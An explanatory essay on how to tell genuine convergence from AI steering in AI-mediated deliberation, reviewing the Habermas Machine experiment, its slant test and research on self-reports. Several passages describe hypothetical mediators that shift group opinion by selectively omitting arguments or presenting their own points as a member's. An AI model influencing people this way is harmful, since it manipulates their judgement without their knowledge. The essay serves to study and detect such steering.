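# Telling genuine convergence apart from model steering in AI-mediated deliberation

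## What separates convergence from steering?

In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system does work in a group discussion that a human chair or mediator would otherwise do. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It may summarise what members have written, ask them questions, or draft a statement that the whole group could accept. Researchers have proposed AI mediation as a quicker and cheaper way to run exercises such as citizens' assemblies, in which a small, randomly selected group of citizens discusses a public issue.

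After AI-mediated deliberation, group members often hold closer views than they did at the start. They may have persuaded one another, or the AI system may have moved them, and the result can look the same either way. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) notes that consensus formed under the influence of AI agents may resemble, from the outside, consensus formed without it, though the agents in that paper joined groups as ordinary members, not as mediators.

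### One round of deliberation

A mediator is the person or AI system that guides a group's discussion or drafts its joint statement. The best-known procedure for an AI mediator is the one used by the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

About five people take part. Before the discussion, each gives a position rating, which is their stated agreement with a proposal (for example, that the voting age should fall to 16) on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each person then privately writes a short paragraph with their opinion and usually some reasons. The mediator uses these paragraphs to draft several candidates for a group statement, a text meant to express what the group can jointly endorse. The members rank the candidates and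 privately write critiques of the winner. The mediator then drafts revised statements based on the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. The members rank these too, and finally choose between the best first draft and the best revision. One question takes about fifteen minutes. After the last question, the members rate their positions again.

In this procedure the members never address one another. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call this caucus mediation and point out that it spares participants the social pressure of a face-to-face meeting. It also means that members learn about each other's views only from text the mediator wrote. In other experiments, members and the AI system all post in a live chat, so members can compare the AI's summaries with the original messages.

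### Three outcomes with the same spread

Suppose five people rate a proposal 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, giving a mean of 4.4. Suppose we also know how they would end up rating it under each of three mediators, though nobody could know this in practice.

| | Ratings | Mean | Highest minus lowest | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4.4 | 5 | |
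| After mediator A | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 1 | 0 |
| After mediator B | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 1 | +1.0 |
| After mediator C | 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.4 | 1 | −1.0 |

Convergence is a fall in the spread of position ratings within a group. All three mediators produce the same convergence, shrinking the gap between the most extreme members from five points to one. Drift is a shift of the average position rating in one direction, whatever its cause. It is zero under A, one point upwards under B and one point downwards under C. Steering is the part of an opinion change that would have been different under another mediator, with the same people and question. It is one point when B is compared with A, and two points when B is compared with C.

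A researcher who recorded only the spread would report three equal successes, even though all five people end up supporting the proposal under B and none do under C.

Something close to this happened in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), where groups of three divided real money among charities after five-minute text discussions. In the larger of its two studies, each of 225 groups held one discussion without a facilitator (the paper's term for a mediator) and two with a language model that followed different instructions each time. Facilitation did not significantly change how closely members agreed, but the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less under one facilitator and 3.8 points less under the other than when groups talked alone. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory, and it was not planned in advance. Agreement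 was also high without a facilitator, which left little room for it to rise. The result still shows why agreement and the allocation itself need separate measurement, since a report on agreement alone would have missed the shift in funding.

### Steering as a counterfactual difference

The definition of steering compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let Y(m) stand for the mean position rating that a group would give after deliberating under mediator m, and Y(m′) for the mean rating that the same group would give on the same question under mediator m′. Then

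steering between m and m′ = the average of [Y(m) − Y(m′)] over all the groups in the study.

Each group produces only one of these two values. A group that has deliberated under B cannot supply the other by discussing the question again under A, because its members remember the first discussion and start from the opinions it left them with. Parisi and colleagues put each group through several conditions, but they changed the charities each time and randomized the order, so their comparison also relies on averages over many groups.

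Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average difference between mediators A and B, even though they cannot observe the difference for any one group. If a lottery assigns 100 of 200 groups to each mediator, the 100 that go to A are a random sample of all 200, so their mean result estimates the mean that all 200 would have reached under A. The same holds for B. The difference between the two means estimates how much the choice of mediator steers results on average. Chance will leave some imbalance between the halves, which shrinks as the number of groups grows. The sample size is the number of groups, not people, because five members who have influenced one another are not five independent observations. The method also assumes that groups do not affect each other and that people do not abandon one mediator more often than the other.

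Steering is defined relative to a baseline, so comparing two mediators with the same slant, meaning the same tendency to favour one side in what they write or emphasise, will show no steering between them even if both push hard. The baseline can also be a human mediator or no mediator at all, and researchers answer a different question with each. An average can also hide shifts that cancel out. In the charity task, the shares in each round add up to the whole budget, so the average shift across that round's three charities is always zero. Parisi and colleagues could find steering only by looking at each charity separately.

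### What drift can and cannot show

A group's drift in one direction does not by itself show that the mediator is slanted. The group may have moved because the better arguments favored that direction, and it would then have moved the same way under any competent mediator, or under none.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 American participants. Before a group discussion that involved no AI, they either talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views, did a written exercise with the same purpose, or watched an irrelevant video. Between the first and last ratings, opinion on a seven-point scale moved 0.34 points against live facial recognition by the police and 0.33 points against work requirements for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.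 If the study had included only chatbot users, the chatbot would have seemed a likely cause of the shift. But the direction of movement did not differ between the three conditions, and the video contained no argument on either issue.

Li and colleagues also compared how far individuals moved in total, which averaged 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with the written exercise and 0.79 with the video. They take the similarity as a sign that the chatbot does not systematically steer people. That reading is reasonable but somewhat generous, because failing to find a difference is weaker than having evidence that there is none. The stronger claim needs an equivalence test, which can provide evidence that any effect is smaller than a stated margin.

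An unchanged average is no more conclusive. In the group of five with a mean of 4.4, one person might make a strong argument for the proposal in her private paragraph. Most mediators would include the argument in the group statement, and the mean would rise to 5.4. Mediator A would leave it out, and the mean would stay at 4.4. Comparing ratings before and after would show no drift under A, even though the mean would be a full point lower than under most other mediators. A mediator can influence a group as much by preventing a shift as by causing one, and only a comparison with another mediator can reveal this.

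### Other reasons why opinions change

Steering competes with several other explanations for any change in ratings, and more than one of them usually operates at once.

People may learn a fact from briefing material, another member or the mediator. Tessler, Evans and colleagues discuss AI systems that would act as on-call experts during a deliberation, and they warn that the line between improving a discussion and "cooking the books" is a fine one. People may also find another member's argument convincing, which is the change that deliberation is meant to bring about. In caucus mediation, members see each other's arguments only through the mediator's drafts, so separating the members' influence from the mediator's requires a study designed to do so.

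Conformity means moving towards the majority view because it is the majority view. In Tessler and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Conformity would produce that pattern, but so would the majority having more people to think of arguments.

The mediator can also steer a group by choosing which points to pass on, in what order and in what words. Based on the chat transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that their facilitators turned unusual proposals into anchors (numbers that pull later judgements towards them) just by repeating and formalising them. No one had instructed the models to favour a charity. Small tendencies like these may also add up. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model and simulations on social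 network data to show that a bias in an AI system placed between users can grow as it spreads through the network.

A mediator's authority can make its statements more persuasive. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the philosophy of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people who believe an AI system is neutral may examine its statements less critically. Sætra is conjecturing about the Habermas Machine's participants and did not measure this effect. If the conjecture is right, the effect will be hard to detect by comparing two AI mediators, because participants would trust both equally.

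Finally, people sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 17.4 per cent of those who watched the irrelevant video changed their rating directly afterwards, before any discussion. This can look like convergence when researchers form groups from people whose first ratings were far apart, since unusually high or low answers tend to be less extreme the second time. Li and colleagues used the first rating to form groups but measured convergence from the second, which removes much of the problem.

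Repeated measurement and a common briefing should have the same effect under every mediator, so they cancel out in a randomised comparison, while the effects of selection and framing do not. New information, conformity and the members' own arguments may or may not cancel out, depending on how much of them passes through the mediator's text.

### Which influence is objectionable?

Steering, as defined here, is a quantity, and whether a given amount of it is wrong is a separate judgement. There are two main positions on this. On what may be called the origin view, any change that originates with the mediator is objectionable, because a deliberation should yield the members' own judgement. On the bypass view, only changes that bypass the members' reasons are objectionable.

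The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) provided the usual standard for this debate, which is that "no force except that of the better argument" should count in an ideal deliberation (quoted in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, 2024). His early work found the same idea in the coffee houses and salons of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains, private citizens there set aside differences of rank, at least in principle, so that arguments were judged by general standards of validity. If the speaker's status is irrelevant, an argument from a mediator should count for as much as the same argument from a member, which favours the bypass view. But Habermas's standard is harder to use in defence of a mediator trained to maximise agreement, because a pull towards agreement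 for its own sake is a force other than argument. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe that Habermas never argued for structuring deliberation towards consensus as its goal.

In a test case, five residents are discussing whether to close a street to cars, and none of them thinks of ambulances. In its draft, the mediator correctly mentions that the street is the quickest route to the hospital. The residents consider this and find it convincing, and their mean rating falls from 4.4 to 3.4. A mediator that relayed only the residents' own points would have left the rating at 4.4, so by definition this is one point of steering.

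Someone who holds the origin view must object to the mediator's influence, and has reasonable grounds. The mediator has no stake in the street and nobody can vote it out. The same model may also serve thousands of groups, which gives whoever chose it a small say in all of them. Yet the same objection applies to expert witnesses at citizens' assemblies, and few people want assemblies without experts. It would also count against influence that makes groups more accurate. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that 56.5 per cent of groups with a language model as facilitator identified the correct candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without one. The question about the street has no correct answer in that sense, and a facilitator can improve accuracy by drawing out what members already know, so the result does not justify letting mediators add arguments. It does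 suggest that banning all influence could make some groups less accurate.

A deeper problem with the origin view is that it presupposes an opinion the group would have held if left untouched. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, deny that a collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, because polls, voting platforms and AI summaries all rest on design choices. An unmediated chat is also a procedure, and the fastest typists may dominate it. It can serve as a baseline, but there is no special reason to think it shows what the residents really think.

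On the bypass view, the ambulance argument is harmless because it is rational persuasion. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also treats it as generally unproblematic because it respects autonomy, but allows that it can still do harm.

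Bypassing is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes that if it means something like subliminal advertising, hardly any everyday manipulation qualifies. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, but this leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which the target notices. Still, a mediator that drafts group statements could influence people in hidden ways. If it presents its own argument as "some of us are worried about ambulances", the residents will think a neighbour raised the concern and may defer to it for that reason. The argument is as sound as before, but part of its effect now comes from a false impression of who made it.

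The boundary between argument and framing is not sharp. *Habermas and the force of dialectical argument* (1995) notes that Habermas relies on the force of the better argument without explicitly discussing the theory of inference behind it, and it points to the role of metaphor and analogy in scientific reasoning. If a well-chosen analogy can be a good argument, then a mediator's choice of wording cannot be treated as mere presentation.

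Selection poses the hardest problem for the bypass view. Suppose an equally sound point favours closing the street, for example that closure would cut asthma attacks at the school, but the mediator never adds points on that side. Everything the mediator writes survives scrutiny, and the residents reason well from what they are shown, but its choice of what to add still determines where they end up. The same encyclopedia entry concedes that presenting accurate information selectively can be manipulative.

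The bypass view leads to the more sensible judgment of the ambulance argument, as long as the draft attributes the argument to the mediator. But we have to apply the view to a mediator's additions and omissions as a whole, as well as to each argument. One mediator might supply whichever sound argument is missing, on either side, while another supplies only arguments against a proposal. Both would write the same sentence about ambulances in the street discussion, so we can tell them apart only by comparing their behavior across many groups and questions.

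## Did Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine experiment rule out steering?

The Habermas Machine experiment did not rule out steering. Groups agreed more after using the machine than before, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not. But Tessler and colleagues never compared AI mediators with different slants, and their one direct test for slant was too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to matter in practice.

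Tessler and colleagues published the study in Science on 18 October 2024. They collected the data between January and August 2023 from 5,734 adults living in the UK. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so the results describe an AI system several generations older than those in use in 2026.

### How the machine wrote a group statement

The machine combined two versions of Chinchilla that DeepMind had fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of a particular task. The larger one, the generator, wrote group statements. DeepMind had trained it on the opinions and critiques of 578 earlier groups, paired with statements that participants had rated highly. The smaller one used what each member had written to predict how that member would rank any set of statements. DeepMind had trained it on earlier participants' rankings.

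The generator wrote sixteen candidates for each statement. The smaller model predicted how each member would rank them, and the machine combined these predictions in a simulated election. The election used the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs and does not let near-identical candidates split the vote. The machine repeated this process several times to give members several statements to rank. It then applied the same rule to their real rankings to pick a winner, and repeated these steps after the critiques.

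The simulated election ties the machine's output to what members are likely to accept. In their 2026 paper on democratic deliberation, Tessler and colleagues report that this part of the system contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. But the options in both the simulated and the real votes were texts that the generator wrote. They also report that the system had no mechanism to make the candidates diverse or representative, and only prevented exact duplicates. If all sixteen candidates favoured one side of an issue, the election would pick the most acceptable of them, and the winner would still favour that side.

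### How opinions changed

Tessler and colleagues used position ratings from before and after each session of three questions to calculate a group agreement index, which is the percentage of members on the larger side of an issue minus the percentage on the smaller side. If four members agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the index is 80 − 20 = 60 points. A three-to-two split gives 20 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Neutral members count towards neither side.

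The team recruited 1,692 participants in three cohorts for the main part of the experiment and divided them into 349 groups. The index rose by 8.6 points in the first cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third, or about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises the index by 40 points, so an eight-point rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

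A rise in the index can reflect drift as well as convergence, because the index does not measure how spread out the ratings are. The five people in the earlier example start at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 on the seven-point scale, where the index is zero because two agree, two disagree and one is neutral. Mediator A brings them to 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, which raises the index to 40. Mediator B brings them to 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, for an index of 100, and mediator C brings them to 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, for an index of 60. The spread shrinks by the same amount each time, but the index rises most under mediator B, which left everyone above neutral.

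A real fall in the spread of opinions could also have several causes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) distinguishes changes that fit conformity or regression to the mean (extreme answers becoming milder when people are asked again) from changes in which members swap relative positions. It treats these swaps as a sign that people revised their opinions. Researchers could look for such swaps in the Habermas Machine data. Finding them would be evidence against conformity but not against steering, because an argument that the mediator added could also cause them.

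One result suggests that members influenced one another through the machine. The more a participant endorsed the final group statement, the more closely their final rating followed the other members' initial ratings. A mediator that only pushed its own view would not produce this pattern. But the pattern would still appear if the mediator passed on members' opinions and added the same push in every group, because that push would shift everyone's final rating without weakening its link to the others' initial ratings.

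### Shifts in the citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online research platform and discussed a wide range of questions. For a further test, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people representative of the UK population through the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that has run citizens' assemblies. These participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, without the expert testimony that is usual at such assemblies. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

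On five of the nine questions, they did.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

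These analyses were exploratory, and running nine tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a significant result by chance. The shifts on prisons and asylum (P < 0.001 for each) would remain significant after correcting for this. The evidence for the other three shifts is weaker.

Four of the five positions in the table are more common on the British left, while the fifth, national pride, is more common on the right. A uniform left-wing slant therefore does not explain the whole pattern, but a model's slant can vary by topic, so it could be left-wing on prisons and right-wing on patriotism. All five shifts were also towards agreeing with the proposal as worded, which would fit a general tendency to write statements favouring whatever the question proposed.

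Separate groups could have agreed with each other because the better argument won or because the mediator they shared steered them. The assembly included no groups that discussed the nine questions without the mediator, so the agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Tessler and colleagues had three pieces of evidence that bear on this, two of them from other parts of the experiment.

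### Groups that only read each other's opinions

The machine's statements contain other members' views, so groups might agree more simply because people learn what others think. To check this, the team recruited 372 people in 75 further groups, who wrote opinions as usual but then rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement did not rise. The estimated change was −0.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −3 to +2 points.

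This precise result excludes several explanations. Participants in these groups also rated their positions twice, so if repeated questioning or regression to the mean had caused the eight-point rise elsewhere, a similar rise should have appeared here. Reading four other opinions was also not enough to increase agreement, so something about the mediated procedure increased it.

The machine may have helped members see that they had more in common than their separate paragraphs suggested, or it may have steered them with persuasive text that favoured one side. Mediators A, B and C would all have outperformed a group that only read opinions, even though two of them moved the average position by a full point. The article compares the two arms on the agreement index, not on the average position, so the comparison doesn't show which way opinions moved.

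The arms also differed in more than the presence of a mediator. Participants who only read opinions skipped the critique phase, in which members of the main cohorts wrote responses to the winning statement. Writing a critique could change someone's mind regardless of who drafted the statement. The participants who only read opinions also never saw a text labelled as the group's opinion, and such a label might itself encourage conformity. The article describes them as an additional cohort, not as groups randomly assigned to this arm, so they may have differed from the main cohorts from the start.

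In another part of the experiment, members of 50 groups wrote critiques, then compared statements from a machine that had received the critiques with statements from one that had not. They preferred the statements that took their critiques into account. This shows that the machine used the critiques, and that members' extra effort was not the only reason they preferred revised statements. It does not show how much of the change in positions came from writing critiques.

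Reading opinions in silence is also a weak stand-in for deliberation without AI, and the Habermas Machine experiment had no arm in which participants talked. People who talk to one another can move closer without a mediator's statement. In the AI-free discussions that Li and colleagues studied, the distance between the two most extreme members fell by 0.37 points even in groups that had prepared only by watching the irrelevant video. The two experiments used different measures and questions, so their results do not contradict each other.

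### Rounds that the human mediator won

If a human mediator produced the same change in opinion, there would be less reason to attribute it to a slant in the model. Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators were trained in writing group statements and earned a generous bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. In each round, the other five members saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, with no critique phase.

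Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. In the remaining rounds, where the human mediator's statement won, the team found that views had converged to a similar extent. They suggest that convergence may come from caucus mediation itself rather than anything distinctive about the AI mediator. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the article's supplementary material, also reports that the machine and the human mediators raised agreement by about the same amount.

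The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The analysis was exploratory and, more importantly, members read and rated both statements in every round, including those the human won. Someone who preferred the human's wording could still have changed their mind because of a point in the machine's text, so these rounds can't serve as a comparison without an AI mediator.

The groups' own votes also determined which rounds were analyzed. Suppose some groups held opinions that were easy to reconcile. An amateur mediator would write a good statement for such a group and have a better chance of winning, and the members would probably move closer together anyway. Convergence in those rounds would then reflect the groups more than the mediator. Randomly assigning groups to see only a human's statements or only the machine's would remove this problem, but comparing convergence alone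 would still not rule out steering.

A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human ones to reflect the writer's personal opinion. The panel's ratings of whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly and included the minority view did not differ significantly between the two. This is mildly reassuring about obvious bias, but a slant created by omitting an argument is hard for readers to notice, and the ratings do not measure how a statement affects people who read it as their own group's opinion.

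### How the slant test worked

The most direct evidence comes from a test of whether opinions shifted in the same direction after slanted statements. To score which side a text takes, the researchers used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they encoded one sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two. A text's position score is where it falls along that line.

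The score works reasonably well for individual opinions. It correlated at 0.64 with participants' own ratings, so it accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in them.

The researchers then gave each group in the citizens' assembly a bias score for each question. This is the fraction of the machine's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, the one in the middle when the opinions are put in order. Finally, they tested whether a higher bias score went with a larger proportion of members changing their view to "agree". In simplified form, the model is

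proportion who change to "agree" = a + b × bias score + chance variation.

If slanted statements move people's opinions in the direction of the slant, b should be above zero. The estimate was 0.11, with a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.07 and a P value of 0.152. If slant had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about 15 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the result is not statistically significant.

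### How large an effect the test leaves open

The 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is 0.11 ± 0.14, or from about −0.03 to 0.25. The data are compatible with no effect and also with an effect more than twice as large as the estimate.

The article describes both the bias score and the outcome as proportions. If both run from 0 to 1, a slope of 0.25 means that the share of members changing to "agree" would be 25 percentage points higher in a group whose statements all leaned towards "agree" than in a group whose statements all leaned the other way. A comparison with an evenly balanced set of statements is more realistic and halves the difference to about 12 points, or to between 5 and 6 points at the estimated slope of 0.11. Support for easier asylum rose by 12 points, so the test cannot exclude an effect as large as one of the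 two clearest shifts it was meant to explain. The comparison is rough, because the rise in support is a net figure and some people moved in the opposite direction. An effect of 12 points would also require the statements to lean entirely one way.

Given its standard error, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a slope of 0.20, which is about 2.8 standard errors, and would probably have missed a much smaller one. An equivalence test would have failed for any margin below 0.11, because the estimate itself is that large.

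The bias score also contains error because the encoder places texts only approximately, and random error in a predictor pulls the estimated slope towards zero. If half of the variation in the bias score were noise, the true slope would be about twice the estimated one. The calculated interval is not adjusted for this.

### A slant that every group receives

More data would narrow the interval, but the slope b would still miss steering that affects every group equally, because it depends on differences between groups. Suppose the machine's wording persuades an extra tenth of the members of every group to support fewer prison places, whatever the group's bias score. The slope is then zero, and the whole effect ends up in the constant a, together with the effect of good arguments and anything else that all the groups had in common.

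The assembly's most striking result was that separate groups moved the same way on the same question. A slant shared by all the statements on a question would also produce this result, and the slope is poorly suited to detecting it. The test might detect a slant that was stronger on prisons than on Brexit, if the encoder captured the difference, but nine questions allow little comparison.

The machine's reputation could also have influenced participants, and because this would have affected all the groups alike, it would not show up in the slope. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had generated the group statements. In a May 2025 letter to Science, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised concerns about how perceived objectivity affected participants' judgements. According to MINT Research's short summary of the letter, *Letter in Science (2025)*,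 they argue that people's trust in the machine may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method, and they call for research into how such perceptions affect outcomes.

### Why the bias scores are not a fair comparison

The experiment did not randomly assign which groups received statements that leaned towards "agree". The machine wrote each statement from the group's own opinions, so the bias score depends partly on who was in the group. Those opinions also affect how ratings change, which can distort the slope in either direction.

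Suppose five opinions on a proposal have position scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, where 1 stands for full agreement. A statement that gives every member equal weight will score about 0.6, the mean. This is below the median of 0.7, so the statement counts as leaning towards "disagree", although the group as a whole favours the proposal. If the one dissenter then adopts the majority view, the data will show a "disagree" statement followed by a change to "agree". Such cases pull the slope down and could hide a real influence of slant. They may be common, because Tessler and colleagues found that revised statements gave minorities 36 per cent of the weight on average, although minorities made up 29 per cent of members.

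The slope can also be too high. If one member makes an unusually good case for admitting more asylum seekers, the statement will probably lean that way and the other members may be persuaded. A high bias score then coincides with a change to "agree", even though the member's argument caused the change. A significant positive slope would therefore not have proved steering either.

Randomly assigning slant, as in a mediator swap, removes both distortions. The machine's own randomness offers a partial remedy, because the generator writes different candidates each time it runs. Researchers with access to the original models could run the same opinions through the machine many times and calculate the group's average bias score. Any difference between this average and the scores of the statements members actually saw would be due to chance, and so unrelated to who was in the group. Analyzing these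 differences would avoid most of the confounding, but it would still miss a slant common to all the runs.

### What one line from "disagree" to "agree" leaves out

To test for slant, the team split each encoded text into a position on a single line, which gives the bias score, and a residual, which they discarded. Differences in framing, emphasis and choice of argument therefore affect the result only as far as they move a text along that line.

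*habermas machine* recounts a session in which group members wrote their opinions on compulsory voting. The winning statement leaned against compulsion and proposed a compromise that no participant had mentioned, in which the government would use non-coercive methods to raise turnout. Four of the five members ended up opposed to fines for not voting. The session does not show that the new proposal persuaded them, but if it did, the machine supplied the deciding idea. This would not be visible on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", where the statement would look like an ordinary compromise with a moderate lean.

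In the main analysis, about 96 per cent of the group statements had position scores within the range of the members' own opinions. This is only limited evidence against steering. In a divided group that range covers much of the scale, so a statement could sit close to one end and still count as a compromise.

### What Tessler and colleagues concluded

Tessler and colleagues state their conclusion more cautiously in some places than in others. In the results section, they write that the slant test "argues against the claim that LLM bias drives the consistent change in belief". In the summary, they write more firmly that the shifts are "not attributable to biases in the AI". In the discussion, they write that their analyses verified that biases in the model did not politically slant the statements, and they also call for vigilance in any real use.

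The wording in the results section is the easiest to defend. A slope well above 0.25 would have been a warning sign, and the test makes such a slope unlikely. The interval does not support the firmer versions of the claim.

The team had run a similar test on movement towards the majority in the main cohorts. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move significantly further that way (b = 0.058, standard error 0.07). The team inferred that any such movement was due to the content of the statements, not mere exposure to the majority view. The same objections about precision apply to this inference. If it is correct, steering is a more pressing concern, because the machine wrote that content.

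In their January 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say the slant test "revealed no statistical relationship", but do not give the estimate or its uncertainty. They are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they call the encoder-based measure an imperfect check on whether candidate statements represent a group, because common ground often involves new framings that go beyond the members' initial opinions. They also acknowledge that it is hard to ensure that the model's errors do not subtly bias its output. They recommend continued monitoring, human intervention when the system goes wrong, and tools that would let members see and correct the machine's predictions of their preferences.

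These are sensible safeguards, but the correction tools would address only one route to steering. Members could fix a wrong prediction of how they would rank the candidate statements, but they could not tell from that prediction which arguments the generator had left out of every candidate.

The questions and the participants' responses are public, and other researchers have started to use them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) pools the machine's statements from different groups into eight sets, one per topic, with about 70 entries each, to evaluate a measure of ambiguity. That work does not concern steering, but ambiguity matters for interpreting the results because five people can endorse a vague statement while meaning different things by it. A reanalysis aimed at steering could start by comparing the direction in which average position ratings moved in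 the mediated groups and in the opinion-reading groups, for any question that both discussed. The groups would still differ in critique writing and recruitment, but the comparison would at least measure drift instead of agreement.

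## Why can participants' reports and ratings not settle the question?

Participants know whether they enjoyed a deliberation, and they usually know whether their opinion moved. Steering, however, is the difference between what they thought afterward and what they would have thought under a different mediator. Because they met only one mediator, even honest and observant participants cannot report that difference.

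Researchers ask participants whether they changed their minds, what changed them, and whether the process was fair or satisfying. People are fairly good at telling whether they changed their minds, but much worse at naming the cause. Their satisfaction is worth measuring for its own sake, but it can be high even when a mediator has shifted the group's decision.

### "Did you change your mind?"

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiment reported moving closer to the group in 30.1 per cent of rounds and not changing in 60.3 per cent. In a group of five, the first figure is an average of about 1.5 people per question.

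These answers fit the modest rise in agreement that Tessler and colleagues calculated from position ratings, and they make it less likely that the rise came only from people using the scale differently the second time. But they do not show which position the group moved toward. Take the five people who start at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, and suppose they stay in the same order. Everyone changes except the person who started at 4 under mediator A, the person who started at 6 under mediator B, and the person who started at 3 under mediator C. In each case four of the five would truthfully report a change, although the final averages are 4.4, 5.4 and 3.4.

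A report of "no change" is just as hard to interpret. If a mediator left out an argument that would have persuaded a member, that member would also report no change, and the report would be accurate.

People also have to remember what they used to think. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on several issues, including bussing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. They later put students who shared a view on bussing into small groups with another student who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued the opposite case. Most of the students moved towards his side. Goethals and Reckman then asked them to recall their original answers, and warned them that those answers were on file. Students who had supported bussing remembered having opposed it, on average. Students who had not taken part in a discussion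 remembered accurately.

If the same thing happens in AI-mediated deliberation, people will under-report change most where the influence was strongest. Position ratings taken before and after the discussion avoid the problem, since nobody has to remember their earlier position. The Habermas Machine's participants had also written down their opinions only minutes earlier, so forgetting was probably a smaller problem for them than for the students.

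### "What changed it?"

Asking participants why they changed their minds may not reveal whether a neighbour's argument or the mediator's steering was the cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reviews evidence that people often cannot identify the causes of their own judgements. In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, 52 people chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

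Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible one, such as better knit or finer fabric, and believe it. As evidence, the review describes experiments in which outsiders who had only heard about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of these experiments asked participants for something they could not know. The experimenters found each effect by comparing people in different conditions, and each participant had seen only one condition. This is a good objection to the broad claim that people lack insight into their own minds. But it also gives more reason to doubt that asking group members can reveal steering, because even with perfect introspection they would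 know only how they responded to one mediator.

Experiments on choice blindness go further, by getting people to give reasons for opinions they never held. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in Sweden to rate moral statements in a paper survey. The survey was rigged so that when participants turned back to the first page, two of the statements had changed to their opposites while the ratings stayed the same. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Of the participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53 per cent at least once argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer.

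In 2013 the same group reported a similar experiment from the previous Swedish general election campaign. They secretly altered voters' answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that each voter's survey appeared to support the other side. Voters noticed no more than 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent of voters accepted the resulting overall score. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) then tested whether the effect lasts. Their 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers, and their opinions were still shifted towards the false answers a week later. The shift was considerably larger among participants asked to give arguments for their supposed views.

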